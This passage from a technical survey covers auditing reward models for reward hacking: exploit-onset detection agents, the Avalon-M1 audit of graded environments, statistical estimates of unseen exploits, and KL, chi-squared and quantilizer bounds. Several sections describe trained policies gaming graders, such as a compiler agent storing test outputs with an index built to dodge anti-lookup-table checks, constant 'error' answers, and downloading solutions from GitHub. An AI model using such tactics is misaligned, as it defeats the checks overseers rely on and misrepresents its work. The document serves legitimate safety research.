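Developers who are already training a policy can audit its logs. Wang, Hao and colleagues built an agent for this and tested it on the six CHERRL runs in which exploitation occurred. The agent sees each prompt, response, scoring rubric and total score, but not which part of the score is the planted bonus.

It compares responses from early and late in training, forms a hypothesis about what changed, and measures how common that feature is at several checkpoints. It then narrows the range until it finds where the feature began to rise. The table compares its estimates with the reference onset, which the researchers calculated from the hidden bonus and the frequency of the feature:

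| Rewarded feature and task set | Reference onset (step) | Agent's estimate | Agent's label for the exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-praise, VerInstruct | 478 | 482 | Meta-commentary framing |
| Particular words, VerInstruct | 116 | 132 | Verbosity and "empower" spam |
| Rigid format, VerInstruct | 301 | 383 | Format template |
| Particular words, HealthBench | 91 | 86 | Length inflation |
| Friendly tone, HealthBench | 68 | 75 | Meta-commentary padding |
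| Self-praise, HealthBench | 460 | 454 | Self-praise framing |

The average error was 20 steps. The largest error, for the rigid format, is less serious than it looks because that feature spread gradually and the reference method gives a range of 301 to 443. A simpler monitor, which judged three examples at each of 16 evenly spaced checkpoints, raised no alarm in three of the six runs.

The agent's labels for hacks are less reliable than its dates for when they began. On HealthBench, it called a reward for particular words "length inflation", although its evidence mentioned the phrase "feel free". A version of the agent that used a different language model dated the start of self-praise, also on HealthBench, to within one step but called it a format template. A developer who acted on that label would have tried to fix the wrong feature.

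In one successful search that Wang, Hao and colleagues describe, the agent sampled the whole run, noticed that more and more answers ended with "feel free", measured how often the phrase appeared, and closely checked the steps around the rise. It gave the onset as step 91, which matched the reference value exactly.

In the failure case, a development version that used another language model mainly compared the first checkpoint with the last. It correctly recognised an exploit in the final responses but put the onset at step 631, when the reference onset was step 116. A developer who went back to a checkpoint just before step 631 would have kept a policy that had already been exploiting for more than 500 steps.

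All six runs contained an exploit, so this test can't measure how often the agent would raise a false alarm on a clean run. Each run also had only one planted bias. An ordinary reward model may have several, and they may emerge at the same time.

### What a large training run exposed

Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) report a much larger audit in *Avalon-M1*. Their company, General Reasoning, trained a 120-billion-parameter model to work in teams of agents on tasks from 147 environments. Most of the exploits they describe target grading programs rather than learned reward models.

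The researchers checked the environments before training, then audited the policy's records every one to three days, covering 10,000 to 100,000 sessions each time. They searched for known warning signs, such as attempts to read the grader's files. They also ran two checks that don't require a list of exploits, looking for large groups of sessions with exactly the same score and reconstructing the three best submissions in each environment to see what they did.

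The company made 305 fixes across 114 environment repositories. This table gives the number of repositories with at least one fix in each class, and one repository can appear in several classes:

| Class | Typical fault | Repositories |
|---|---|---|
| **Reward hacks** | | |
| Reference leakage | Feedback or error messages reveal the answer or hidden tests | 60 |
| Constant-answer floors | The same answer every time earns much of the score | 16 |
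| Delegation | A program supposedly written from scratch calls an existing tool | 15 |
| Recoverable solutions | The solution is in the files, version history or an online source | 14 |
| Reward design | Reward grows with tool calls, or passive play matches active play | 11 |
| Lookup tables | The program stores outputs for the public test inputs | 2 |
| **Health and grading** | | |
| Session-killing failures | Server stalls or memory limits end a session | 49 |
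| Termination: repeat submissions | The environment grades the same work again | 48 |
| Misgrading and broken tasks | Wrong references or tests that nobody can pass | 34 |
| Termination: ungraded input | Input that earns no grade ends the session | 24 |
| Concurrency | Agents interfere with each other's files or grading | 24 |
| Hidden results and false positives | The environment hides results or blocks honest work | 23 |
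| Language-model grader failures | The grader times out or gives no verdict | 11 |
| Task pools | Unstable task lists or empty prompts | 3 |

Some exploits were simple. In an environment for writing a WebAssembly interpreter, a program that printed "error" for every input earned 75% of the best honest score, and 53 of 225 sessions ended at exactly that score. Others took considerable work. One agent, asked to write a C compiler, ran an existing compiler on the public test programs and stored the outputs. The environment renamed variables and changed the spacing to catch such tables, so the agent indexed its table in a way that ignored variable names and spacing. The agent matched all 518 altered programs and scored 1,247, while the best honest score was 289.

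Fixing one route often moved the exploit to another. After the company removed solutions from the version history in one environment, 24 of 66 sessions downloaded the original code or its fix from GitHub. Those sessions averaged 0.58, compared with 0.05 for the others.

Zarov and colleagues conclude that "the policy is the most thorough auditor", because many of these classes were first discovered in the policy's work rather than in code review. This is useful evidence that optimisation exposes faults that reviewers miss, but it isn't a fair comparison of the two methods. The reviewers had gone first, so the policy couldn't find any faults they had already removed. The counts also record repairs rather than environments the policy exploited, and their report doesn't say how many classes each method found first.

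### What a failed attack establishes

A failed attack shows only that one attacker, with a certain objective, starting policy and budget, found nothing that the judge recognised. In a controlled experiment by Bukharin and colleagues, a method that rewrote responses in styles such as Shakespearean English had no successes on the 128 held-out prompts, while Adv-RM succeeded against the same reward model on every one. An auditor who had used only the style attack would have reported no successful attacks on a reward model that was easy to exploit.

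A small change to the attacker can make it much less successful. When Bukharin and colleagues gave the two reward models equal weight in the attack reward, the success rate under their strict test fell from 93% to 16%. After two rounds of adversarial training, the full attack no longer worked, and they stopped. The new reward models were more robust to that attack, but another attacker might still have succeeded.

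An attack can fail even when the fault exists, as in the two CHERRL settings where the policy never exploited the planted bonus. If the bonus had been an unknown fault, a developer watching the scores and responses would have seen nothing wrong.

The budget matters most for rare exploits. Suppose a feature occurs in 1 in 10,000 of the starting policy's responses. A rehearsal of 20 steps with 256 responses per step has a 40% chance of producing it at least once. A full run of 400 steps would produce it about 10 times, even without reinforcement. The rehearsal can therefore miss an exploit that the full run finds, even when both use the same reward model and starting policy.

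The starting policy also limits which exploits the audit can find. A small policy may miss exploits that take more skill to write, as Qwen3-4B's difficulty with CHERRL's rigid format suggests. Developers often run such tests with small policies because they need less compute, then train a larger policy against the same reward model.

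## What can be inferred about exploits that no search found?

Even a search that misses most exploits tells the auditor how many responses looked clean, how often each exploit turned up and how much two searches overlapped. Ecologists and software testers use such counts to estimate how many species or bugs they haven't seen, and an auditor can apply the same formulas to a reward model. But these audits usually violate the formulas' assumptions, which mostly makes the unseen exploits look fewer or rarer than they are.

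### Three thousand clean responses

An auditor who examines 3,000 randomly drawn responses and finds no exploit can put an upper limit on how common exploits are. If a share p of all responses contains one, the chance of n clean responses in a row is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

```
(1 − p)^n = 0.05,   so   p ≈ 3/n = 3/3,000 = 0.1%
```

The bound shrinks only in proportion to the sample, so a bound of one in a million takes 3 million clean responses.

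The calculation assumes that the responses are independent and that the auditor recognises every exploit. If either assumption fails, the bound is too low. For example, the 3,000 responses might be 30 answers to each of 100 prompts. If an exploit appears in every answer to some prompts and never in answers to the rest, the auditor has only 100 independent samples, and the bound is about 3%. If the judge recognises one exploit in five, the bound for 3,000 independent responses is 0.5% instead of 0.1%. If the judge scores a fault as highly as the reward model does, the clean responses put no bound on how often it occurs.

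A bigger problem is that the responses must also come from the distribution that the claim is about. Samples from the reference policy give an upper bound on how often that policy writes exploits. The bound allows a feature that appears in 0.1% of its responses, but in the earlier example such a feature reached 96% of responses under strong optimisation. Applying the bound to an optimised policy requires a separate limit on how much more often that policy can write any given response than the reference policy does.

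### Exploits that turned up only once

When a search finds exploits, how often each one appears gives more information about those the search missed. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) traces this idea to Fisher, Corbet and Williams, who used counts of rarely seen animals to study the species that a sample had missed. *Besting Good–Turing* (2025) recounts how Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed a related estimator from codebreaking work at Bletchley Park, and how Good published it in 1953.

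Suppose a search produces 200 hits, each a confirmed case of a bias, and the hits fall on 40 distinct biases. Twelve of the biases turned up only once. The Good–Turing estimate is:

```
chance that the next hit is a new bias  ≈  (biases seen once) / (hits)  =  12/200  =  6%
```

To see why, suppose we pick one of the 200 hits at random and treat it as the last to arrive. The chance that no earlier hit involved the same bias is 12 in 200.

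The 6% is a share of future hits, not the number of missing biases. There could be one fairly common missing bias or a thousand rare ones. A related formula, Chao1, estimates how many are missing from the number of biases seen once and the number seen twice. If six biases turned up twice, alongside the 12 that turned up once, it gives about 12²/(2 × 6) = 12 unseen biases, or 52 in all. With the same counts, a standard approximation gives a 95% interval of roughly 1% to 11% for the 6%.

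Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, brought these estimators into software testing. He applied them to fuzzers, programs that generate huge numbers of inputs in the hope of crashing another program. Each input plays the part of an animal, and the path it takes through the program's code is its species. Böhme ran a fuzzer on an image-processing library for a week. His figures imply the following estimates:

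| Time | Inputs | Paths found | Found once | Found twice | Chance that the next input takes a new path | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 63.6 million | 4,944 | 447 | 70 | 7 in a million | 6,370 |
| 24 hours | 124.8 million | About 5,100 | 95 | 42 | 0.8 in a million | 5,200 |
| 7 days | 973 million | 5,392 | – | – | – | 5,408 |

The fuzzer found no crash. Any crashing input would have belonged to an undiscovered species, so the next input is no more likely to cause a crash than to take a new path. The estimated total number of paths was less steady. It fell by more than 1,000 between the first two rows, and by the end of the week the fuzzer had found nearly 200 more paths than the 24-hour estimate.

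Böhme stresses that such estimates cover only the inputs the fuzzer can generate, and compares this to a light trap that misses insects that aren't attracted to light. A search for reward model biases has the same limit. If its language model never generates a certain kind of feature, that feature can't produce a hit, and the Good–Turing estimate leaves it out. The estimate could fall to zero while many exploits of that kind remain.

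The method also assumes that each species stays as easy to find throughout the search as it was at the start. Böhme's fuzzer broke this assumption by modifying inputs that had reached new paths. The estimates were usually still accurate, but ten minutes into the run, he forecast that coverage would reach 71.7% of the program's statements in another five minutes, and it reached 83.3%. The search by Wang and colleagues also builds on its earlier finds. One lucky step, such as the one from typing errors to extra spaces, could lead to a group of biases that could not have been predicted from the previous hits.

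*Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas, 2026) proposes the same fraction as a cautious guide for releasing software. The fraction overstates the risk on average, but not in every sample. In the paper's simulation of 20 equally common bugs and 50 reports, the average estimate was 8.1% and the average true value was 7.7%, but the estimate matched or exceeded the true value in only 57% of samples. An auditor who needs an upper bound should therefore add a margin for sampling error.

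How the auditor groups the hits can matter more than any of this. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) applied Good–Turing to items proposed by language models. With fine grouping, nearly every item was its own species, and the estimated chance that the next item would be a new species stayed near 100%. An auditor of a reward model who counts "quotation from an unnamed minister" and "quotation from an unnamed agency" as separate biases raises the estimate, while merging all the hits into a few broad classes can bring it down to zero.

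An auditor who wants to use Good–Turing has to keep repeated hits, because removing duplicates before counting destroys the information the method needs. Wang and colleagues' list of ten confirmed biases has one entry for each, so the method would put the chance of a new bias at 10/10, or 100%.

### Overlap between two audits

Ecologists can estimate how many fish live in a lake by marking one catch, releasing it, and counting the marked fish in a second catch. Software engineers use this method, capture–recapture, to compare lists of faults from independent inspectors.

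Suppose one audit finds 20 biases and another finds 15, with 10 in common. The first audit found two-thirds of the second audit's biases. If it found two-thirds of all biases, there are 30:

```
total  ≈  20 × 15 / 10  =  30
```

Together the audits found 25 different biases, which leaves about 5 unseen. Chance alone gives this total a standard error of about 3.4.

The estimate assumes that finding a bias in one audit doesn't make it more likely to turn up in the other. This fails whenever some biases are easier to find than others. For example, suppose a reward model has 60 biases, 20 easy to find and 40 hard, and each audit finds an easy bias 70% of the time and a hard one 5% of the time. Each audit will find about 16 biases, with about 10 in common, so the estimated total is about 26. Together the auditors will have found about 22 biases and will believe that only about 4 are missing,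 when the real number is about 38, nearly all of them hard to find.

Audits that use similar language models to propose features and judge responses are especially likely to miss the same things. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared pairs of models on two sets of benchmark results. In at least 97.5% of pairs, when both models were wrong, they gave the same wrong answer more often than chance would predict. Agreement was higher for models from the same developer and for more accurate models. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average.

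These are exam questions, so they provide only indirect evidence about audits, because a shared wrong answer isn't the same as a shared failure to notice a bias. But if shared failures are common, two audits will overlap more than independent audits would, and the estimated total will be too low. Using a different kind of search for the second audit, such as a policy trained to attack the reward model, should help, as long as the two audits don't rely on the same judge.

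Other mistakes make the estimate too high. If the auditors describe three shared biases so differently that nobody matches them up, the overlap falls from 10 to 7 and the estimated total rises to 43. The estimate will also be too high if two audits divide the topics between them, because they will find fewer of the same biases.

### Recovering planted faults

An auditor can measure a search's recall by planting faults and counting how many the search finds. One way to plant a fault in a reward model is to add points to the score of every response with a chosen feature, as Wang and colleagues did with section headers and lists. If the search finds 7 of 10 planted features, its estimated recall is 70%, with a 95% interval of about 40% to 89%.

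If the same search found 14 natural biases, dividing by the recall gives an estimated total of 20. The interval for recall gives a range of 16 to 35. Both the estimate and the range depend on natural biases being as easy to find as planted ones.

Exploits that no search found are probably harder to find than planted ones. *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs* (2022) compared planted and natural bugs in 16 programs, using eight fuzzers and more than 733,000 hours of processor time. The planted bugs were easier to find, as measured by median discovery time. If a search finds 70% of planted biases but only 35% of natural ones, then finding 14 natural biases implies a total of 40, rather than the 20 estimated from the planted rate.

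Planting one fault at a time can make recall look even better. In *Beyond Single Bugs* (2025), Llama-3.3-70B found 94% of the vulnerabilities in code when each file contained one, but 62% when each contained three. Qwen2.5-72B fell from 91% with one per file to 39% with nine. The models tended to stop after reporting a few. A language model that proposes biases from a batch of responses may also stop early, although nobody has tested this for reward models.

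Testing a search on biases that earlier audits found would avoid artificial faults, but it is also likely to overstate recall on unknown biases, because the known ones are those that somebody managed to find. *Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth* (2026) has the same problem. It uses real vulnerabilities from security tests, bug bounties and a company's own engineers, and each source tends to turn up certain kinds of fault.

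### Biases that nobody instilled

The estimates above treat every reported bias as real. Automated auditors also report biases that may not exist, and running them more often makes this worse.

In *Distill to Detect*, Talaei, Chinta and colleagues (2026) trained versions of a small Llama model to have a hidden preference for either owls or the soft drink Fanta. An auditing agent called Petri then questioned each model in 30 sessions. Petri was told to look for a preference, but not which one. It identified the owl preference in 37% of sessions and the Fanta preference in 33%.

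In about 25% of sessions across both models, however, the auditor reported a bias in favour of nuclear energy, which nobody had instilled. In about 60% of those cases, it was the auditor's only conclusion. An auditor who flags a bias after any positive session would be very likely to report this one. If sessions are independent, the chance that at least one of ten reports it is:

```
1 − 0.75^10  ≈  94%
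```

Talaei and colleagues therefore count how many sessions report the same preference. This removes one-off errors but only weakly separates the nuclear-energy finding from the real biases. In 30 sessions, the nuclear-energy finding's 25% rate gives 7 or 8 reports, compared with 10 or 11 for the biases the researchers had instilled. To solve this, they first amplify the hidden bias by training a small add-on to the base model to imitate the suspected model. After that, Petri found the owl preference in 70% of sessions and the Fanta preference in all of them.

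The model may have had a slight preference for nuclear energy before anyone modified it. Running the same audit on the original model would help settle this. For a reward model, an auditor can check more directly by testing each reported feature with counterfactual pairs on new prompts.

Without such a check, false findings make some estimates too high and others too low. If 6 of the 12 biases seen once are false, the Good–Turing estimate should be about 3% instead of 6%. Recurring false findings make the capture–recapture estimate of unseen biases too low. If 5 of the 10 biases that both audits found are false, the real counts are 15 and 10, with 5 in common. The estimated total is still 30, but the audits have found only 20 real biases, so the estimated number unseen rises from 5 to 10.

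### Estimating the rate of a rare hack

When the auditor already knows what an exploit looks like, importance sampling can estimate its rate from far fewer samples. The auditor draws text from a source that produces the exploit often, then gives each hit less weight to correct for this:

```
estimated rate  =  average of  [ 1 if the response is an exploit, otherwise 0 ] × p/q

p = probability of the opening text under the model being studied
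q = probability of the same opening under the source
```

If the source writes an opening 1% of the time and the model writes it one time in a million, each exploit that follows the opening counts as 0.0001 of an exploit. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) used deliberately unsafe versions of a model as the source and, from 500 samples, estimated harmful output probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. Ordinary sampling would need about 10,000 responses to produce one harmful output.

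EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, tried the method on reward hacking. Its researchers used programming problems whose automatic checkers each had a known flaw, and compared the results with those of a sound checker. They fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20b on some kinds of exploit and tracked its use of ten others. To get the opening text, they trained a copy of the model to write exploits without reasoning, then let it reason before answering and used the start of that reasoning.

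To check the estimates, they also measured how often the model hacked without any help, with up to 64 attempts per problem:

| Training checkpoint | Estimated exploit rate | Measured exploit rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0000003% | 0.029% |
| 6 | 0.005% | 0.30% |
| 15 | 0.000005% | 0.45% |
| 25 | 0.031% | 1.1% |
| 44 | 1.2% | 6.6% |
| 76 | 140% | 35% |
| 228 | 110% | 61% |

At the first three checkpoints, the estimates were 60 to 100,000 times too low. They came close to the measured rates only once hacking was common enough to find by ordinary sampling, and some later estimates exceeded 100%.

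The formula is correct on average over enough samples, but it needs the source to produce the openings that most often lead the model to an exploit. The source here reasoned openly about cheating, but most early exploits did not involve such reasoning. At checkpoint 15, 35 of the 56 exploits contained no words such as "cheat" or "bypass" in their reasoning, and EleutherAI describes the early exploits as looking accidental. An auditor who used these estimates to decide whether a training run was safe would have greatly underestimated the risk.

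The trend in the estimates was more useful. It perfectly separated 6 cases in which an exploit later passed a 10% rate from 10 in which it didn't, using only the first few checkpoints. However, 8 of those 10 came from models that had not been trained on exploits, which made them easy to distinguish. The researchers also used fine-tuning on examples instead of reinforcement learning, partly because EleutherAI's earlier attempts with Qwen 3 models had produced hacking very slowly unless the models were prompted to hack.

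The researchers had built all the exploits in this experiment into the checkers. EleutherAI acknowledges that someone could estimate the rate of one class of hack precisely and still miss another class with a higher rate.

### Forecasting from a smaller sample

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate how bad the worst case will be when a model receives far more queries than anyone has tested. For each test query, they measure the probability that the model's response shows a chosen behaviour. This probability can be informative even if no sampled response shows the behaviour. They then convert it into a score and fit a straight line to the ten highest scores:

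```
score = −log( −log(probability) )
score of the 1-in-n query  ≈  c + d · log n
```

Suppose the riskiest query in 100 has a 1 in 10^6 chance of producing the behaviour, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a 1 in 10^4 chance. The exponent has shrunk from 6 to 4, which is two-thirds of its size. Extending the line means assuming that the exponent shrinks by the same factor with every further tenfold increase in the number of queries. The riskiest query in 10,000 would then have a chance of about 1 in 460, and the riskiest in 100,000 about 1 in 60.

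Jones and colleagues tested this with requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They generated 100,000 queries for each substance and made forecasts from samples of 100 to 1,000. For comparison, they fitted a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ones. The errors below are in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means a factor of ten:

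| Quantity forecast | Average error, line | Average error, bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Highest probability for any query | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a risk threshold | 0.76 to 0.84 | 3.31 to 4.04 |
| Chance of at least one harmful output (from 1,000 queries) | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of 50. Jones and colleagues also report that 72% of forecasts of the highest probability were within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% missed by an average of at least 3.5 orders of magnitude. The line's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve. The line is the more cautious method, but an auditor can't treat its forecast as an upper bound.

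Most of these tests used the probability of a particular sentence or keyword, which takes little compute to calculate. In a smaller test with Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled complete responses to 10,000 queries and checked them for keywords. The average error for the riskiest query was only 0.17 orders of magnitude, but they limited this test to substances for which the first 100 queries had not already shown a high risk.

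A developer could use the same method to forecast how often a finished policy will use a known exploit across many more prompts than the audit covered. But Jones and colleagues varied only the number of queries, not the kind, and they kept each model fixed. During reinforcement learning, the policy changes at every step, so probabilities measured before training can be far too low by the end, even for the same prompts.

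## Can harm from unknown exploits be bounded without naming them?

An exploit that is rare under the reference policy can become common only if the optimised policy moves away from the reference policy. Developers who limit that movement therefore limit how common any such exploit can become, including those nobody has named. How much protection they get depends on how they measure the movement.

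### Sixteen draws from the reference policy

Suppose that a share e of the reference policy's responses contain an exploit of any kind. Best-of-N can return an exploit only if at least one of its N draws contains one:

```
P(chosen response contains an exploit)  ≤  P(at least one of N draws does)

=  1 − (1 − e)^N  ≤  N · e
```

If 3,000 responses are all clean, the 95% upper bound on e is 0.1%, and with N = 16 the probability is at most 1.6%. This limit doesn't depend on the reward model's scores, because even a reward model that gave every exploit an infinite score could only choose among the 16 responses it received. The limit is therefore the same for triple spaces, a combination of ten features, or a backdoor hidden by a malicious supplier.

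The bound still depends on the judge recognising every exploit in the sample. If the judge recognises only one in five exploits, the bound rises to 8%.

The bound is also an average over prompts. Suppose that 1% of prompts concern conspiracy theories and that a tenth of the reference policy's answers to them contain an exploit, so that e is 0.1%. Best-of-16 could then return an exploit for 81% of the conspiracy-theory prompts, which is less than 1% of all prompts.

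The same argument limits the average harm. Best-of-N makes no response more than N times as likely as it was under the reference policy, so the average harm can't grow by more than a factor of N. If each exploit lowers true reward by 3 points and e is 0.1%, the average loss is 0.003 points under the reference policy and at most 0.048 under best-of-16.

### What a limit on KL divergence adds

Reinforcement learning doesn't choose among a fixed number of draws, so developers usually measure its movement by KL divergence. Let K be the divergence and p the share of the optimised policy's responses that contain an exploit. Sorting responses into two groups, exploits and the rest, can't increase the divergence between two policies. This gives:

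```
K  ≥  p · log(p/e) + (1 − p) · log( (1 − p)/(1 − e) )
   ≥  p · log(1/e) − log 2

so    p  ≤  (K + log 2) / log(1/e)
```

The second line holds because p·log p + (1 − p)·log(1 − p) is never below −log 2. At K = 10 nats and e = 0.1%, the bound is 10.69/6.91, or about 1.55, which rules nothing out because a probability can't exceed 1. A tighter derivation wouldn't help, since a policy that writes only exploits, in the same proportions as the reference policy does, has a divergence of log 1,000, or 6.9 nats, which is less than K.

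The table gives the bound for other values:

| Exploits under the reference policy | K = 1 | K = 3 | K = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a thousand | 25% | 53% | No bound |
| 1 in a million | 12% | 27% | 77% |
| 1 in a billion | 8% | 18% | 52% |

An auditor would need about 3 billion clean responses to justify the last row. Even then, the policy could write an exploit half the time at 10 nats.

Best-of-16 has a KL divergence of at most 1.84 nats. If an auditor knew only this, the formula would allow exploits in 37% of responses, compared with the 1.6% derived directly. KL divergence averages the logarithm of how much more common each response has become, so a policy can make a few responses hundreds of times more common while adding little to the divergence. The direct figure is lower because best-of-16 can't make any response more than 16 times as common.

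### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) built a general method on this kind of limit for a 2016 workshop. A q-quantilizer ranks the actions in a base distribution by their proxy reward and picks one at random from the top fraction q. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), the expected cost of a 0.1-quantilizer is at most 10 times that of the base distribution, and that of a 0.01-quantilizer is at most 100 times.

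The proof takes one line. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, states the key property, which is that a quantilizer chooses no action more than 1/q times as often as the base distribution does:

```
expected cost  =  sum over actions of  Q(a) · cost(a)
               ≤  sum over actions of  [ D(a)/q ] · cost(a)
               =  (1/q) · expected cost under D
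```

Here Q is the quantilizer's distribution, D is the base distribution and no cost is negative. For q = 1/16, the factor is the same as for best-of-16, but the quantilizer raises scores more because it makes every response in the top sixteenth 16 times as likely. If scores follow a bell curve, the quantilizer gains 1.97 standard deviations on average, compared with 1.77 for best-of-16.

Nobody can rank all of a language model's possible responses, but developers could approximate such a ranking by sampling 160 responses and picking one at random from the ten with the highest scores. The sample contains 160e exploits on average, and each has at most a one in ten chance of being picked, so the probability of picking an exploit is again at most 16e.

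Carey turns the cost bound into a guarantee about true reward. Let k be the average amount by which the proxy overestimates the true reward under the base distribution. If the proxy never underestimates, then:

```
quantilizer's true reward  ≥  quantilizer's proxy reward − k/q
```

In the earlier example, a feature in 1 of 1,000 responses added 2 points to the proxy and subtracted 3 from the true reward. The proxy overestimates those responses by 5 points, so k = 0.005. With q = 1/16, the quantilizer's true reward is at most 0.08 points below its proxy reward.

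The guarantee weakens if the proxy sometimes underestimates, because hidden benefits can then offset hidden harms in the base distribution's average, while selection keeps the harmful actions and drops the ones that offset them. If the proxy can underestimate by up to c points, Carey's bound falls by a further (1 − q)c/q, so a quantilizer has no guarantee when c is unlimited. For q = 0.1 and c = 1, the further drop is 9 points.

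Carey also tested approximate quantilizers, which learned to imitate the highest-scoring human demonstrations in three simple games. In all three games, they earned more true reward than agents trained to maximise the proxy, but they clearly beat plain imitation only in the one that involved making a one-legged robot hop. They did somewhat worse than imitation in the pinball game, the only one that met the conditions for the guarantee.

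A quantilizer is only as safe as its base distribution. For a reward model, the assumption is that the reference policy rarely produces the exploit. The online essay *when to use quantilization* argues that a teacher may forget to penalise some failures, but shouldn't leave out mistakes they often make themselves. The assumption fails for the policy Hahm and colleagues built to mention "AI" in 45% of its responses.

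MIRI also notes that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. The factors multiply when a system selects separately at each step. If an agent picks the best of 16 options five times in a row, a harmful sequence can become up to 16^5 (about a million) times as likely. To keep the factor at 16, developers would have to select once among complete sequences.

### A guarantee from correlation

The bounds so far treat a response as either an exploit or not. *Correlated Proxies* instead starts from the correlation between the proxy and true rewards, ρ, measured on the reference policy's behaviour. It defines a proxy as any reward for which ρ is above zero, and its main theorem limits the damage from optimising one:

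```
gain in true reward        1     ⎡ gain in proxy reward       ____________ ⎤
───────────────────   ≥   ─── ·  ⎢ ────────────────────   −  √(1 − ρ²) · χ² ⎥
        σ_true             ρ     ⎣       σ_proxy                            ⎦

χ²  =  average over the new policy's behaviour of  (new probability / reference probability)  −  1
```

The gains are relative to the reference policy, σ is a standard deviation under that policy, and the square root covers the whole product (1 − ρ²)·χ². The chi-squared divergence, χ², rises much faster than KL divergence when a policy favours very rare behaviour, because it averages the probability ratio itself rather than its logarithm.

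The proof scales both rewards to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the reference policy, then subtracts ρ times the true reward from the proxy. Under that policy, the remainder has mean 0 and variance 1 − ρ². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, changing the policy can raise the average of any quantity by at most its standard deviation times √χ², so the remainder's average can rise by at most √((1 − ρ²)χ²). Any proxy gain beyond that must come from true reward.

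Take the 1-in-1,000 exploit again, and suppose the proxy matches the true reward exactly on all other responses, where both have a standard deviation of 1. Their correlation is then about 0.988. Best-of-16 has a χ² of at most 7.3 and gains about 1.77 standard deviations of proxy reward, so the theorem guarantees a true gain of at least 1.36 standard deviations. A policy that writes only the exploit has a χ² of 999. The theorem then allows a loss of about 3.0 standard deviations, which is almost exactly what such a policy would lose.

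The Cauchy–Schwarz step also gives a limit on how often exploits occur, p ≤ e + √(χ²·e(1 − e)). For best-of-16 and e = 0.1%, the limit is 8.6%, compared with 37% from KL divergence and 1.6% from counting draws.

The theorem assumes that both rewards have finite variance and that the policy never does anything the reference policy couldn't do. *Correlated Proxies* also proves that, for any correlation ρ between 0 and 1, in some problems a policy can improve both rewards but the guaranteed gain is never above zero. Developers can't calculate ρ without measuring true reward, and if their judge overrates the same responses as the reward model, they will overestimate it.

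Researchers tested this approach in five environments. In one, the proxy for good traffic flow is average speed, and a policy that optimises it learns to block motorway on-ramps so that the cars already on the motorway can go faster. The table shows the median true reward over five runs, where higher is better:

| Environment | Reference policy | Proxy only | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on states and actions |
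|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Insulin dosing (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Watering tomatoes in a grid | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |
| RLHF | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |

Both penalties prevented the collapse caused by optimising the proxy alone, though the KL penalty still led to a slight loss in insulin dosing. In that task, a policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step stays close to the reference policy in its actions, but the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. A penalty on the states the policy reaches detects this drift.

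For a chatbot that gives a single response, the two ways of measuring divergence are equivalent, so only the switch from KL to χ² matters. The RLHF results differ by only 0.13, which is less than the variation between runs with the KL penalty. The "true" reward was itself a larger reward model. The table also shows each method at its best penalty strength, which developers couldn't identify without measuring true reward.

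### When extreme scores are not rare enough

A KL penalty can fail completely, which is a more basic weakness than the loose bound above. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that this can happen when the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme errors become rarer more slowly than any exponential curve. Some policies then earn an arbitrarily high proxy reward with almost no KL divergence from the reference policy, while their true reward stays close to that policy's.

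To build such a policy, choose a very high score t and raise the probability of scoring above it to c/t. The average score rises by at least about c. For example, suppose that the reference policy's average score is 0 and that it exceeds t with probability 1/t³. A policy that aims to gain 10 points has these options:

| Score t | Reference policy's chance of exceeding t | New chance | KL divergence | χ² |
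|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 1% | 0.15 | 100,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 10^18 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 100 million |

The more extreme the score, the less KL divergence the policy needs for the same gain. The KL penalty therefore barely discourages the behaviour that should worry developers most, while a χ² penalty discourages it more strongly as the score becomes more extreme.

The N·e bound holds despite this objection because it doesn't use the size of the scores. The KL bound on p also holds, provided that developers impose a firm limit on K. A penalty with a finite β doesn't impose one, and Fluri and colleagues' results on regularisation depend on the same gap. The chi-squared theorem holds if the rewards have finite variance. The quantilizer's cost bound holds too, but heavy tails can make it useless in practice. If one response in a million does a million points of harm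 and the rest do none, the average harm is 1 point, but an auditor who reads 3,000 responses will almost certainly measure zero.

Kwa and colleagues prove that weakening the KL penalty raises the true reward without limit if the reward model's errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and the true reward has no upper limit. They tested two open reward models and found the results mostly consistent with light tails. They also searched for token sequences with extreme scores. A policy that used the best one 1% of the time would gain less than 0.03 points while adding about 13 nats of KL divergence. This is reassuring about those two models, although the search covered a tiny part of the more than 10^2000 possible sequences.

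Light tails alone aren't enough, however. Gao and colleagues saw true reward fall under optimisation, and Kwa and colleagues think the likely reason is that errors depend on quality. In one of their examples, the proxy is correct on average at every level of quality, but it errs only on responses of middling quality. Strong selection then favours middling responses that the proxy overrates, and the average true reward returns to where it started.

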